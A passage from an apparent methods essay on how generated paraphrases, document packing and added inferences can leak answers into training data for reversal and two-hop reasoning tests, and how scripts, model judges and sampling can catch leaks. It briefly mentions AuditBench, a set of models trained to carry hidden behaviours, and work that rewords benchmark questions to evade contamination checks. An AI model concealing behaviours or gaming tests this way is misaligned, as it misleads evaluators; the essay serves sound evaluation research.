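Separating the documents made the test hard, and the best average score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B. GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German with one prompt, but with that same prompt they scored close to zero on the other tasks. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies. The training text seems to rule out a direct link from the aliases to German. However, a model that had learned a general tendency to reply in German to prompts about unfamiliar assistants would produce the same scores. Ruling that out would require checking how often the model replied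 in German when the prompt described one of the other chatbots.

### Short documents in one training sequence

Even if every document contains only one fact, the training software may join them. Models train on sequences of a fixed maximum length, and filling the unused space with blanks wastes computing time, so software often packs several documents into one sequence, with a marker between them. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two ways of handling the boundary. Under ordinary causal masking, the standard practice in pretraining at the time, the model predicts each token from everything before it in the sequence, including earlier documents. Under intra-document masking, it uses only the earlier tokens of the same document.

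If the document about Russ's marriage comes before the one about Hay's birthplace, the model predicts the town from

$$p(\text{Showing} \mid \text{Russ is married to Hay}, \ldots, \text{Hay was born in})$$

with ordinary masking, and from

$$p(\text{Showing} \mid \text{Hay was born in})$$

with intra-document masking. The first is almost the same as for the joined text, with other documents possibly in between. With ordinary masking, an audit therefore has to treat the whole packed sequence as one document. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*, proved that models can capture much stronger dependencies between pieces of text in the same training example than between pieces in different ones.

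How often the two facts meet depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose there are $n$ documents, of which $a$ state the first fact and $b$ state the second, and the software shuffles them and packs $k$ into each sequence. The expected number of pairs in which the first fact comes before the second in the same sequence is

$$\frac{ab(k-1)}{2(n-1)}$$

With 30 wordings of each fact and 40 documents per sequence, a dataset of 68,580 examples would produce about 0.26 such pairs in each pass, while one of 1,200 documents would produce about 15.

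Even 15 pairs need not leak the answer, because random packing puts Showing after every other person's name about as often as after Russ's, and the model sees the wrong towns after Russ's name as often as the right one. Packing leaks the answer when it brings related facts together more often than unrelated ones. That can easily happen if a script writes all the documents about Russ and Hay to a file consecutively and nobody shuffles the file before packing.

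Researchers can also put related documents together on purpose. To improve pretraining, Zhao and colleagues tried a method that searches for documents with similar wording and packs them together. In a two-hop dataset, such a method would tend to put Russ's marriage next to Hay's birthplace because both documents contain the name Hay.

Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) showed in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* that packing related documents into the same training sequence can affect what a model learns. They trained models on Wikipedia articles from two sets of multi-step questions and packed together articles listed for the same question, including some irrelevant ones. On one set, Gemma 2 2B answered 58.6% of questions correctly when each article had its own sequence and 63.7% when each sequence held two. When the researchers stopped the model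 from attending across article boundaries, the advantage of packing shrank to 2.5 points. With twice the batch size, it was 0.2 points.

Better recall could explain the gain from packing, because the models wrote out the relevant articles from memory before answering, despite the word "latent" in the title. The experiment therefore doesn't show that packing creates direct links to answers, and one result counts against such links. Keeping the same articles together throughout training should strengthen any link between them, but accuracy fell to 57.0%, slightly below training without packing. The gain appeared only when the groups or the order of the articles changed from one pass to the next.

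Putting documents in the same batch does not carry this risk, because the model can't attend from one sequence to another. In the same experiment, Gemma's accuracy stayed between 58.6% and 60.1% as the batch size rose from 32 to 256 without packing.

Experimenters who teach small sets of invented facts can turn packing off, since the extra computation is minor at that scale. With larger datasets, they can use intra-document masking, which slowed training by about 4% in Zhao and colleagues' implementation. If they do neither, they need to check the packed sequences as well as the separate documents, and repeat the check whenever the software regroups the documents.

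## How a text generator adds conclusions and worked examples

When a text generator reverses a sentence or joins two sentences, it uses only facts that the experimenter supplied. But it can also add things the source facts don't state, such as a conclusion that follows from them, a detail about the real world, or an example of a chatbot in use.

The abilities that make language models good at paraphrasing also lead them to add things. A model told that one animal is taller than another can infer that the second is shorter, and may offer this as a rewording. Models have also been trained on text about most well-known people, places and products, so they can easily add a detail about one when paraphrasing a sentence that mentions it. Prompts for variety make additions more likely, because English has only so many ways to say, for example, that a chatbot answers in German. A model that has to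 produce hundreds of different sentences about this will soon run out of rewordings and have to add other content.

### A German reply and the creator of Scala

Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the chatbots' tasks using the same prompt as for the aliases, in which they asked for variety and did not forbid additions. A script discarded sentences that lacked a required phrase, such as "German", but a sentence with added material could still contain the phrase and pass.

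Suppose ChatGPT had written: "Ask Pangolin about the weather and you'll hear 'Es ist sonnig', because it only speaks German." This is an accurate description, and it would pass the script. But part of the loss on it is

$$-\log p(\text{Es ist sonnig} \mid \text{Ask Pangolin about the weather and you'll hear})$$

The test prompt also gives Pangolin's name and a question, and any reply in German counts as correct. Training on this sentence trains the tested behaviour directly, so a model could pass by imitating the example instead of acting on the description. The researchers saw the risk and checked the paraphrases by hand for examples of the tasks.

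Quokka, the chatbot that always gives the same reply, is a special case because its source fact already quotes that reply, so every faithful paraphrase contains the exact words needed to pass the test. GPT-3's perfect score on Quokka is therefore weaker evidence of out-of-context reasoning than its scores on antonyms and calling codes.

The second example is a paraphrase about Nadia that also names Scala's creator. It could take two forms:

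- "Her favourite language is Scala, which Martin Odersky created."
- "Her favourite language is Martin Odersky's Scala."

If the text has already named Nadia, both sentences reveal who created her favourite language, but the second probably teaches it better. In the first, a model that already knows who created Scala can predict "Martin Odersky" from the word "Scala", so training changes little. In the second, Odersky's name comes before "Scala", so the model has to predict it from Nadia alone. This trains the direct link between Nadia and Odersky that the experimenter wanted to avoid.

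The first sentence can still distort the result. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B didn't know all the real-world facts needed to answer the two-hop questions. Paraphrases that stated the missing facts would teach them to the model. Its two-hop score could then rise because it had learned more about programming languages, even if it was no better at combining facts.

### Adding inferences on purpose

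*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration of what added conclusions can do. The researchers added them deliberately, because models often reason better about facts in their prompt than about facts they learned in fine-tuning. They had a language model draw inferences from facts in its prompt, then added the results to the fine-tuning data.

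One of their prompts is for rephrasing a single sentence and generating new statements that follow from it. Its example answers for "trillips are taller than zax" are that trillips have greater height than zax, that zax are shorter than trillips, and that zax have lower heights than trillips. All three look like ordinary paraphrases, but the last two put zax before trillips. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, reordering like this was enough to raise backward scores sharply.

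The other main prompt contains the whole training set, followed by one target document. Its instructions are to rephrase that document or reason through its consequences, and to be as explicit and complete as possible. The generator can therefore combine facts that the experimenter put in different documents.

The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on four kinds of data. One was the set of fictitious celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. The other three used invented words:

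- A hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different opening phrases. The test was whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the same sentence with "more".
- Sixty-nine syllogisms. For example, a training text states that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and the model has to choose "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements.
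- A hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, described in 2,200 short articles. It copies real relations but disguises them, so that dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model might read that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to judge that gruds are rony.

The model did not see the answer options. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each one and took the most probable as its answer. They also tested the model without fine-tuning but with all or part of the training data in its prompt.

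| Test | Fine-tuning alone | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Comparisons, reversed | Lowest of the three | Somewhat better | Best |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best |
| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | Lowest of the three | Better | Better, often the best |
| Hierarchy, categories with only one known fact | Low | Barely better | Still low |

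A score near zero on the celebrities is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names. In training, some celebrities' names appeared both before and after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen after descriptions, whatever the question. Added sentences that end with a tested celebrity's name could therefore help both by removing this disadvantage and by linking the name to the right description.

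In the last row, the training data included only a category's parent, and the test covered everything that follows from it. The generator saw the whole dataset, so it could have written out every one of these conclusions, yet the score stayed low. A generator may miss conclusions, and a model may fail to learn the ones the generator writes, so a prompt that can cause leaks doesn't necessarily produce a high score.

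Lampinen and colleagues used the hierarchy to compare the two prompts with a third, which shows the generator one document at a time. All three gave better results than no augmentation. The whole-dataset prompt generally did best, but the differences were modest and the best prompt varied from test to test.

The single-sentence prompt helped with syllogisms, even though a generator that sees one sentence at a time can't state the conclusion unless that sentence contains both premises. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning the premises better, or in both directions, and then combining them itself. The evidence is limited because the researchers cut every training document into separate sentences for this comparison. That sometimes lowered the scores of the model trained without augmentation, which makes the gains look larger.

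### Why splitting documents into sentences helps

Splitting augmented documents into sentences consistently improved results. An augmented document often states the same fact several times. If "trillips are taller than zax" comes first, the model can use it to predict "zax are shorter than trillips", so it learns little from the second sentence. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that splitting helps because the model then has to predict the second sentence without the first.

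The strength of a leak can depend on how the training software divides the text. Splitting the text between sentences would separate two facts that a generator had put in neighbouring sentences, which removes one possible leak in a two-hop test. But a conclusion stated in a single sentence stays whole, and the model may learn it better as a result of the splitting.

### What the gain measures

When the generator wrote "glon are less dangerous than femp", it had the original comparison in its prompt. Fine-tuning then made the new sentence more probable, and the test checked whether that sentence was more probable than the false alternative. The generator had already made the inference in context, so the fine-tuned model only had to learn the result. This would be true even if the same model generated the sentence and was then fine-tuned on it, because it would have reasoned with the fact in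 its prompt and then memorised its own conclusion.

Lampinen and colleagues similarly argue that the reversals and syllogisms were always implicit in the data, and that computation can make such information easier to use without adding any. They compare this to "learning by thinking", in which a person or machine gains knowledge by reasoning about information it already has. Developers often let models reason at length before answering. This method instead does the computation once, during training, so the facts need not be in the prompt later. It also worked for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which on some tests did worse with the facts in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

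These scores are good evidence that the method can teach a model new knowledge, but they can't show that a fine-tuned model infers things for itself, because its training text may already contain the answers.

Worked examples raise a different problem if they include reasoning steps. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions. With eight training examples, results improved when a sentence identifying the kinds of function involved came before each answer, but not when it came after. One explanation they offer is that the model learned to write the sentence at test time and used it to find the answer. That would be reasoning in context, so a generator that adds explanations to its examples could change the kind of reasoning a test measures.

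### Reversals that no sentence stated

On the hierarchy, the model also scored above chance on reversals after fine-tuning alone. Lampinen and colleagues think that other facts in the training set supported the answers. Suppose the model learns that birds include eagles and is tested on the reversal, "eagles are a type of bird". If the training text also mentions that eagles have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds through their wings. The researchers describe this route as associative, though not logical.

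The celebrity descriptions provide no such help because each is unrelated to everything else in the dataset. In a connected body of facts, a search for reversed sentences would miss this kind of support, since each sentence about eagles and wings may not reveal the answer on its own. This is another reason to use a model trained on the original text as the baseline, as with the Wikipedia articles.

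### Consequences that draw on outside knowledge

Deductive closure training also fine-tunes a model on conclusions. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write the text it was then trained on, and they examined that text by hand. The model lists statements that follow from a given fact or contradict it, then estimates how likely each one is to be true. The method keeps the most probable logically consistent set. To teach a new fact, researchers treat it as true and discard whatever conflicts with it.

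The researchers applied this to the reversal-curse data with a general prompt that asks for three implications of a claim. The prompt doesn't ask for reversals, and its only example is about Cleopatra. The generator nevertheless produced many:

| Training statement | Statements reversed by the generator | Backward accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Backward accuracy, deductive closure training |
|---|---|---|---|
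| Names a celebrity's parent | 22% | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Description, then name | 43% | 3.0% | 15.7% |
| Name, then description | 6% | 3.7% | 10.7% |

The shares in the second column are rough because they come from a check of about 350 outputs across several experiments. The generator often reversed statements that began with a description but rarely reversed those that began with a name, which suggests that it tends to put the person first. Name-first source facts may therefore be safer in a reversal test. However, these outputs came from a prompt for implications, and a prompt for paraphrases could give different rates.

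The number of reversals alone does not explain the accuracy. The score on facts that put the description first was only 15.7%, possibly because the backward test requires an exact match to a long phrase. The parent facts are about real celebrities, so pretraining may have helped the model somewhat on those.

The same check found that the generator had added details from its own knowledge. Given the statement that Sadie Frost's mother is Mary Davidson, it wrote that Mary Davidson is the mother of a British actress. The new sentence puts the parent first but doesn't name the child, so it only partly answers the question "Who is Mary Davidson's child?"

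Additions were common in another experiment, which taught the model altered facts about real people and asked multi-step questions about them. Akyürek and colleagues found that 24% of the implications they checked contained information the model had added. Given the statement that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the generator wrote that he was born in Finland. That doesn't follow, but it could still leak an answer. If a test asked in which country Billups's sport is popular, a model trained on the false sentence could produce "Finland" without using the fact that his sport is pesäpallo.

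A second prompt explicitly required outside knowledge. The generator had to list five facts related to the claim, then draw conclusions from the claim and those facts. In the prompt's example, the claim is that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. One related fact is that the capital of Russia is Moscow, and one conclusion is that the capital of Hawking's home country is Moscow. This is the same kind of addition as naming Scala's creator in a sentence about Nadia. With this prompt, the share of outputs that included the model's own knowledge rose to 33%.

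Training on the generated implications also made the model's answers much more accurate. When the researchers taught ten altered facts at a time, accuracy on the multi-step questions was 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.0% with simple implications and 41.7% with implications that used related facts. With 1,000 altered facts, the figures were 4.1%, 8.1% and 12.3%. These gains are useful for updating a model, but the generator had the new fact in its prompt when it worked out the consequences, so the scores don't measure how often the trained model combined the facts itself.

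### Text about every pair of entities

Deductive closure training starts from single statements, whereas *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) aims to teach a model the contents of whole books and articles. Its method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the important people, places and ideas in a document and then, with the document in its prompt, write about how each pair or group of three is related. Ordinary paraphrases repeat the connections that an author made, while this text also covers those the author left implicit.

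The researchers turned 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents lowered accuracy slightly, and adding more paraphrases brought much smaller gains. Without this additional training, the model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages while answering.

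Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model. Let $M(x,y)$ be 1 if the trained model knows how $x$ relates to $y$, and 0 if it doesn't. At first it knows only the relations that the source states. In each round, the generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations between them:

$$x \to z_1 \to \cdots \to z_k \to y$$

If the text generator finds a chain, it writes text that relates $x$ to everything further along the chain, and training sets those entries of $M$ to 1. For the pair Russ and Showing, it would find the chain through Hay and write that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. The trained model could then answer the two-hop question because the answer was in its training text.

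After $t$ rounds, the share of relations that the model knows is roughly

$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the source states, and $C$ depends on how many pairs are connected by a chain. Some pairs are easier to reach than others, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of pairs whose chance of being added in a given round is $a_k$. The known share grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off once the generator has written out everything that follows from the source.

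This calculation assumes that the trained Llama model memorises relations and never infers them, and its formula closely fits the measured accuracy as the amount of generated text increases. The gain can therefore be explained without any inference by Llama. The fit doesn't prove that Llama only memorised, because a formula this flexible could fit many curves. The test also wasn't designed to detect such inference, since Llama could write out its reasoning before choosing an answer.

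The generated text might also include information about the books from GPT-4's own training. Without access to the books, GPT-4 answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, less than Llama's 56.2% after training. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's prior knowledge can't explain the whole gain, although it could explain part of it. They also checked some of the generated text against the books and found no factual errors.

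In one example, the trained model does go beyond what the generator wrote. EntiGraph never puts two articles in the same prompt, but after further training to follow instructions, the model could compare a journalist's commentary on American dentistry with his commentary on the film *Fight Club*. The researchers call this example artificial, and a single comparison is not much evidence. Still, questions that span separately processed documents test the trained model better than questions about one document, because the generator could not have worked out the answer.

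### Study notes written with a test in mind

Active Reading leaves the choice of additions to the generator. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had Llama 3.1 8B read a document and propose ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, making analogies, linking a fact to related knowledge or asking itself questions. The model then applied each strategy to the document, and the researchers trained it on the results. They compared this with several other kinds of text, generating about four billion words with each method:

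| Training text | Wikipedia questions answered correctly | Financial questions that ask for stated information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, prompt that describes the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |

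The paraphrasing prompt told the model not to add material. Paraphrases scored low, but the researchers found little sign that the other methods did better by adding answers. They took 100 of the Wikipedia questions and checked whether the generated text was enough to answer them. Most were answerable after 75 passages from any of the methods. Generated questions and answers covered the most, yet the model learned less from them than from Active Reading. The researchers think greater variety explains the difference, as the paraphrases of a document soon became repetitive.

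These questions mostly test facts that the documents state, so including the answers in the training text is not a leak. The prompt that describes the test instructs the generator to imagine it is studying for a trivia competition, list questions that cover the whole document, and devise a study strategy for each question. The generator then writes the training text from the strategies, without seeing the questions again. Even so, in a two-hop test of inference, a strategy for linking facts could easily lead the generator to state the conclusion that the training text is meant to leave out.

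Active Reading also helped less when questions required more than recall. On the full set of financial questions, which includes numerical and logical reasoning, the model scored 26.8% after training with the general prompt. The untrained model scored 44.4% with the documents in its context.

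## Screening paraphrases before training

An experimenter can keep leaks out of the training text by first restricting what the generator writes and then checking its output. Restriction comes first because it takes less work and is more reliable. To check the output, a script can search for forbidden names and changes of order, a language model can judge each document, and a person can read some or all of them.

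### Restricting the generator

The safest generator is a fixed set of templates, like the one Balesni and colleagues used, because an auditor can read a few dozen templates instead of tens of thousands of examples. The auditor still has to check each template against every type of fact it is used for, since the same template can preserve the order of one type and reverse that of another.

A language model can also write the templates. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested whether models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it. They used 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten sentences for each fact, with placeholders for the two names, but the prompt included specific names to make the sentences fit.

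An experimenter worried about added knowledge could leave the names out of the prompt. A generator given only "[person]'s favourite programming language is [language]" can't add that Martin Odersky created the language, because nothing in the prompt identifies the language as Scala. A script can then fill in the names. Placeholders don't prevent reversals, though, because the generator can still put the language before the person.

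If the experiment needs freer text, the next safeguard is to give the generator one fact per call. Each call has to be a new conversation, or the earlier facts will still be in the prompt. This stops the generator from combining invented facts, but it can still reverse a relation or add details about real things.

Limits in the prompt can reduce both risks. Besides forbidding changes of order, Pan and colleagues told the generator to change no facts and keep roughly the original length. The length limit helps because an added conclusion or worked example would make the paraphrase longer. They also asked for only nine paraphrases at a time, which should make the generator less likely to add material.

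Generators don't always follow such limits. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to preserve the meaning of each sentence and output only the paraphrase. Some replies still opened with "Certainly!" or announced that a faithful paraphrase would follow. A second model, used as a judge, rejected 13 to 16% of the paraphrases of ordinary factual sentences. But it also penalised clumsy English, and the researchers used a setting that makes output more random, so the share with added content was probably much lower, though not zero. Experimenters still have to check the text.

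### Searching for names and their order

For a two-hop test, the script takes the first entity and the answer from each tested conclusion and flags any document that contains both. This catches documents that join the two facts, state the conclusion, or link the pair by chance, as in "Russ spent the summer in Showing". If the training software packs documents together, the script has to search the packed sequences too.

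For a reversal test, the script has to compare positions. Let $a_i$ be the positions at which the first item of the source fact appears in a document, and $b_j$ the positions of the second. The document passes if

$$\max_i a_i < \min_j b_j$$

This means every mention of the first item comes before every mention of the second. The rule also flags a name that recurs after the description. That repetition does little harm if the model can copy the name from earlier in the text, so an experimenter could list those cases separately.

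Long descriptions are harder to find than names because a paraphrase changes their words. Pan and colleagues used a keyword comparison to sort their test questions. Running the same comparison on every paraphrase could show which facts the generator had moved.

Invented names make these searches more reliable. Davidson and colleagues chose names so unusual that a model would almost never produce one by accident. When they graded answers by searching for the exact name, the scores closely matched those from a language model. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for invented names that appeared in more than one fact, then ran a script to confirm that none remained. Without shared names, no two facts can form a two-hop chain. Researchers running a two-hop experiment can't apply this rule within a chain, because its facts must share a bridge entity, but they can require that separate chains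 have no names in common.

A search for names fails when a paraphrase uses a nickname, a translation or a description instead. A search for whole sentences fails much more often, as research on benchmarks shows. Developers usually look for test questions in training data by searching for shared strings, such as 13 consecutive words for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a model reword test questions until such a check no longer flagged them. In one maths problem, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". Training on reworded questions raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the original maths test from 28.7% to 95.3%.

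String checks also fail on text that nobody designed to evade them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for material equivalent to programming problems in two benchmarks, then applied the filters several developers had published. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the equivalent pairs for one benchmark. All the filters together removed 10.9% for that benchmark and 0.6% for the other.

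Those failure rates don't apply to a search for two invented names, which still works when all the other words change. But they show that searching for "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" would be nearly useless in a dataset of paraphrases.

The search also has to cover all the training text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose developers checked their training sources for shared runs of 13 words but skipped one source because they assumed it was used only for evaluation. A later check found that 175 of the 450 logic questions in their test overlapped with the training data. In a fact-learning experiment, easily forgotten sources include demonstrations, practice questions and the ordinary text mixed in with the facts.

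### How Berglund and colleagues checked their paraphrases

The chatbot experiments show what a typical procedure does and doesn't check. Berglund and colleagues made their paraphrases in four steps:

1. They wrote five versions of each of the ten chatbot descriptions by hand, including the three for demonstrations.
2. They gave ChatGPT a random selection of the five and asked for 30 "much more varied" sentences in different styles, each containing certain phrases, such as "German".
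3. A script split each reply into lines and discarded any line that lacked a required phrase.
4. They repeated this until they had 300 descriptions of each chatbot, or 3,000 in total, and checked by hand that none showed a chatbot performing its task.

The required-phrase filter is useful because a paraphrase about Pangolin that never mentions German teaches the model nothing about the tested behaviour. But the researchers' filter had no list of things that must be absent, which a script needs to detect content that a paraphrase adds.

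Splitting the replies into lines may have accidentally removed some worked examples. If ChatGPT had put a user's question on one line and Pangolin's German reply on the next, the second line would probably have lacked the word "German", and the script would have dropped it.

The researchers already had tools that could have found many of the one-line examples. To grade the models' answers, they used a language detector for German, a list of countries with their calling codes and a list of adjectives with their antonyms. Running the same tools on the paraphrases would have flagged a sentence in which Aardvark gives the calling code for Zimbabwe. They would have had to run the language detector on quoted words separately, since a few German words in an English sentence would probably not change its result.

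This approach doesn't work for every chatbot. Quokka's description includes its fixed reply, so the grader would flag every accurate paraphrase. Albatross answers questions incorrectly, and no list can contain every wrong answer. The researchers needed ChatGPT to grade that task, and an audit would also need a model or a person to find examples of incorrect answers.

The manual check was therefore essential, and it targeted the leak that mattered most in this test. Most other additions would have been harmless when the prompt named the chatbot and the grader looked only at its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues report the check in a footnote but do not say how many paraphrases they read or whether they removed any. If the sentences averaged 15 words, one person could have read all 3,000 in about three hours.

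### Asking a model to find the answer

A language model judge can recognise a conclusion however the generator worded it. A good way to use one is to give it a single training document and the test question, and ask whether the document alone provides the answer. The judge should not see the other source facts, because it could combine them to work out the answer.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) used a test of this kind on synthetic documents. It studied models that appear to forecast past events but may have read about the outcomes in training. For each of 988 forecasting questions, a model wrote news-style documents that stated the outcome, and the researchers also made versions with the outcome removed. A second model had to answer the question correctly from the documents that stated the outcome and fail to answer it from the versions that didn't.

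The test needs both the clean and the leaking version of a document, because a judge that finds no answer in the clean one may simply be bad at finding answers. If it finds the answer in the leaking version, that shows it can. An audit of paraphrases can likewise include some documents that deliberately leak the answer. The method also suits invented facts better than forecasts, because a judge can guess the answer to a yes-or-no forecasting question but not the name of an invented town.

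The same paper includes a separate screen to reject reworded test questions that hint at the outcome. Experimenters who paraphrase their test questions need a similar check, because a model could infer the answer from a hint in the question even if the training text contains no hints.

A judge and a name search catch different things. The table shows what each should do with five training sentences when the test question is "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

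| Training sentence | Search for "Russ" and "Showing" | Judge asked for the birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Russ's spouse was born in Showing. | Flags it | Flags it |
| Russ married Hay, a native of Showing. | Flags it | Flags it |
| Rusty's wife grew up in Showing, where she was born. | Misses it | Probably flags it |
| Russ spent the summer in Showing. | Flags it | Passes it |
| Hay was born in Showing. | Passes it | Passes it |

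The sentence about the summer doesn't answer the question, so the judge's verdict is correct, but the sentence is still a leak. An audit should therefore discard any document that either check flags.

When one of the facts is real, the judge may have learned it in training. Given only "Nadia's favourite language is Scala", it can then name the language's creator and wrongly flag the sentence as leaking the answer. Requiring the judge to quote the words that contain the answer should prevent most of these false alarms, and a script can check that the quoted words appear in the document.

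Reversal tests need a different screening question, because every accurate paraphrase contains the answer. The judge would have to identify which item comes first, and a script can usually do that more reliably. Judging accuracy would not catch reversed paraphrases, because "Showing is the town where Hay was born" is accurate even though it puts the town first.

Some experimenters ask the judge for a score instead of an answer. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) used such scores after peer reviewers asked whether leaked information could explain some of its results. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how much the variable descriptions in the prompts revealed about the correct answers. The paper describes these ratings as an informed expert assessment, not an objective measurement. Ratings can help an experimenter choose which documents to read first, but they don't measure how many leaks remain.

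### What the judge leaves behind

Suppose 90 of 3,000 paraphrases leak the answer and the judge misses 10% of the leaks. It catches 81 and leaves nine. If it also flags 5% of the 2,910 clean paraphrases, that adds about 146 false alarms. Discarding everything it flags removes less than 8% of the text, which the generator can easily replace, provided the replacements go through the same checks.

Whether nine leaks matter depends on the experiment, but they would be hard to find afterwards. A random sample of 100 of the remaining documents would have only about a 28% chance of containing a leak.

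A 10% miss rate may also be optimistic for leaks that the text implies but doesn't state. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against their own labels for 190 pairs of training texts and programming problems. The judge missed at most 4% of the pairs they labeled equivalent. Among pairs where one task only contained the other, it missed 16.5% on one benchmark and 30.4% on the second. If a paraphrase judge missed 30% of the 90 leaks, 27 would remain.

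A second judge can help measure the errors of the first. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for accuracy and discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases that contained certain keywords. They used GPT-5-mini as the second judge, which scored 4,000 paraphrases in each of eight sets, including those that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. Four sets came from ordinary factual sentences and four from hostile sentences about dolphins or eagles.

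The second judge rejected only 1.1 to 2.1% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. This sounds like a very low error rate, but it is a share of all accepted paraphrases, most of which were good. For an audit, the more useful figure is the share of bad paraphrases that got through. Let $A$ be the share the first judge accepted, $d$ the share of those that the second judge rejected, and $r$ the share of the first judge's rejections that the second would have accepted. If the second judge is always right, the first judge's miss rate is

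$$\frac{A\,d}{A\,d + (1-A)(1-r)}$$

For one set of factual sentences, $A$ was 0.848, $d$ was 0.020 and $r$ was 0.092, which gives a miss rate of 11%. The miss rate ranges from 9 to 13% across the four sets, so the hypothetical judge that misses 10% of leaks is realistic, even with a cutoff as high as 0.95.

On the hostile sentences, the first judge rejected 41 to 61% of the paraphrases, with a miss rate of only 2 to 4%. The second judge would have accepted about a third to a half of the paraphrases the first rejected. A strict judge discards many good paraphrases, but this is usually worthwhile because new ones are easy to generate.

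The second judge isn't always right. Gisler and colleagues read the paraphrases on which the judges disagreed in this way, but nobody checked a sample of those that both judges accepted. The judges' scores were only moderately correlated (between 0.46 and 0.62), but both models came from OpenAI and may miss some of the same leaks. If each judge misses 10% of leaks and their mistakes are unrelated, about one of the 90 leaks survives. If the second judge misses half of the leaks that the first missed, four or five survive.

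The disagreements also show that a judge can overlook a paraphrase that keeps nearly the same words but changes the relation between them. In one source sentence, ecosystems would benefit if money for dolphins went elsewhere. In the paraphrase, they would benefit from more money for dolphins, yet the first judge scored it above 0.95. A leak also differs from a harmless paraphrase in the relation between its words.

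An experimenter can measure the judge's miss rate by mixing known leaks into the text it checks, then removing them before training. The planted leaks should include indirect ones, such as the sentence about Rusty's wife. The estimate will be rough. If the judge misses 10 of 100 planted leaks, its true miss rate for leaks of that kind could plausibly be from 5 to 18%.

For very large datasets, a judge can't practically compare every document with every tested conclusion. Yang and colleagues first used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find the training documents most similar to each test question. They then had GPT-4 judge only those documents. In a training set written by GPT-3.5, they found reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in a programming benchmark. The set was not designed to contain test problems, which is a good reason to audit generated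 text even when the prompts look harmless. The embedding search can miss leaks, however, because a single leaking sentence in a long document may barely change the document's embedding.

### How much reading is enough

A person can notice kinds of leak that nobody thought to check for in a script or a prompt. For small datasets, it is simplest to read everything. Davidson and colleagues spot-checked their 1,500 sentences for leaks between facts and for other errors, but at a dozen words per sentence, someone could have read them all in little more than an hour. For Pan and colleagues, people checked about 150,000 words of paraphrased Wikipedia articles, which would take about ten hours to read.

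Readers can easily overlook a reversed fact because it looks like a good paraphrase. They also get tired, so it makes sense to use scripts to compare names and positions.

Larger datasets allow only a sample. For *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 40,000 documents about each behaviour. If a share $p$ of the documents leak, the chance of reading $n$ random documents and finding no leak is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that a clean sample can't rule out with 95% confidence:

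$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Documents read without finding a leak | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Leaks at that rate in 3,000 documents | Leaks at that rate in 40,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 285 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 89 | 1,180 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 | 397 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9 | 120 |

A clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible with about 90 leaks in a dataset the size of the chatbot descriptions. It is good evidence that the generator doesn't leak constantly, but it doesn't establish that the dataset is clean. Someone would have to read about 780 of 3,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten leaks, and 2,850 if there were only one leak.

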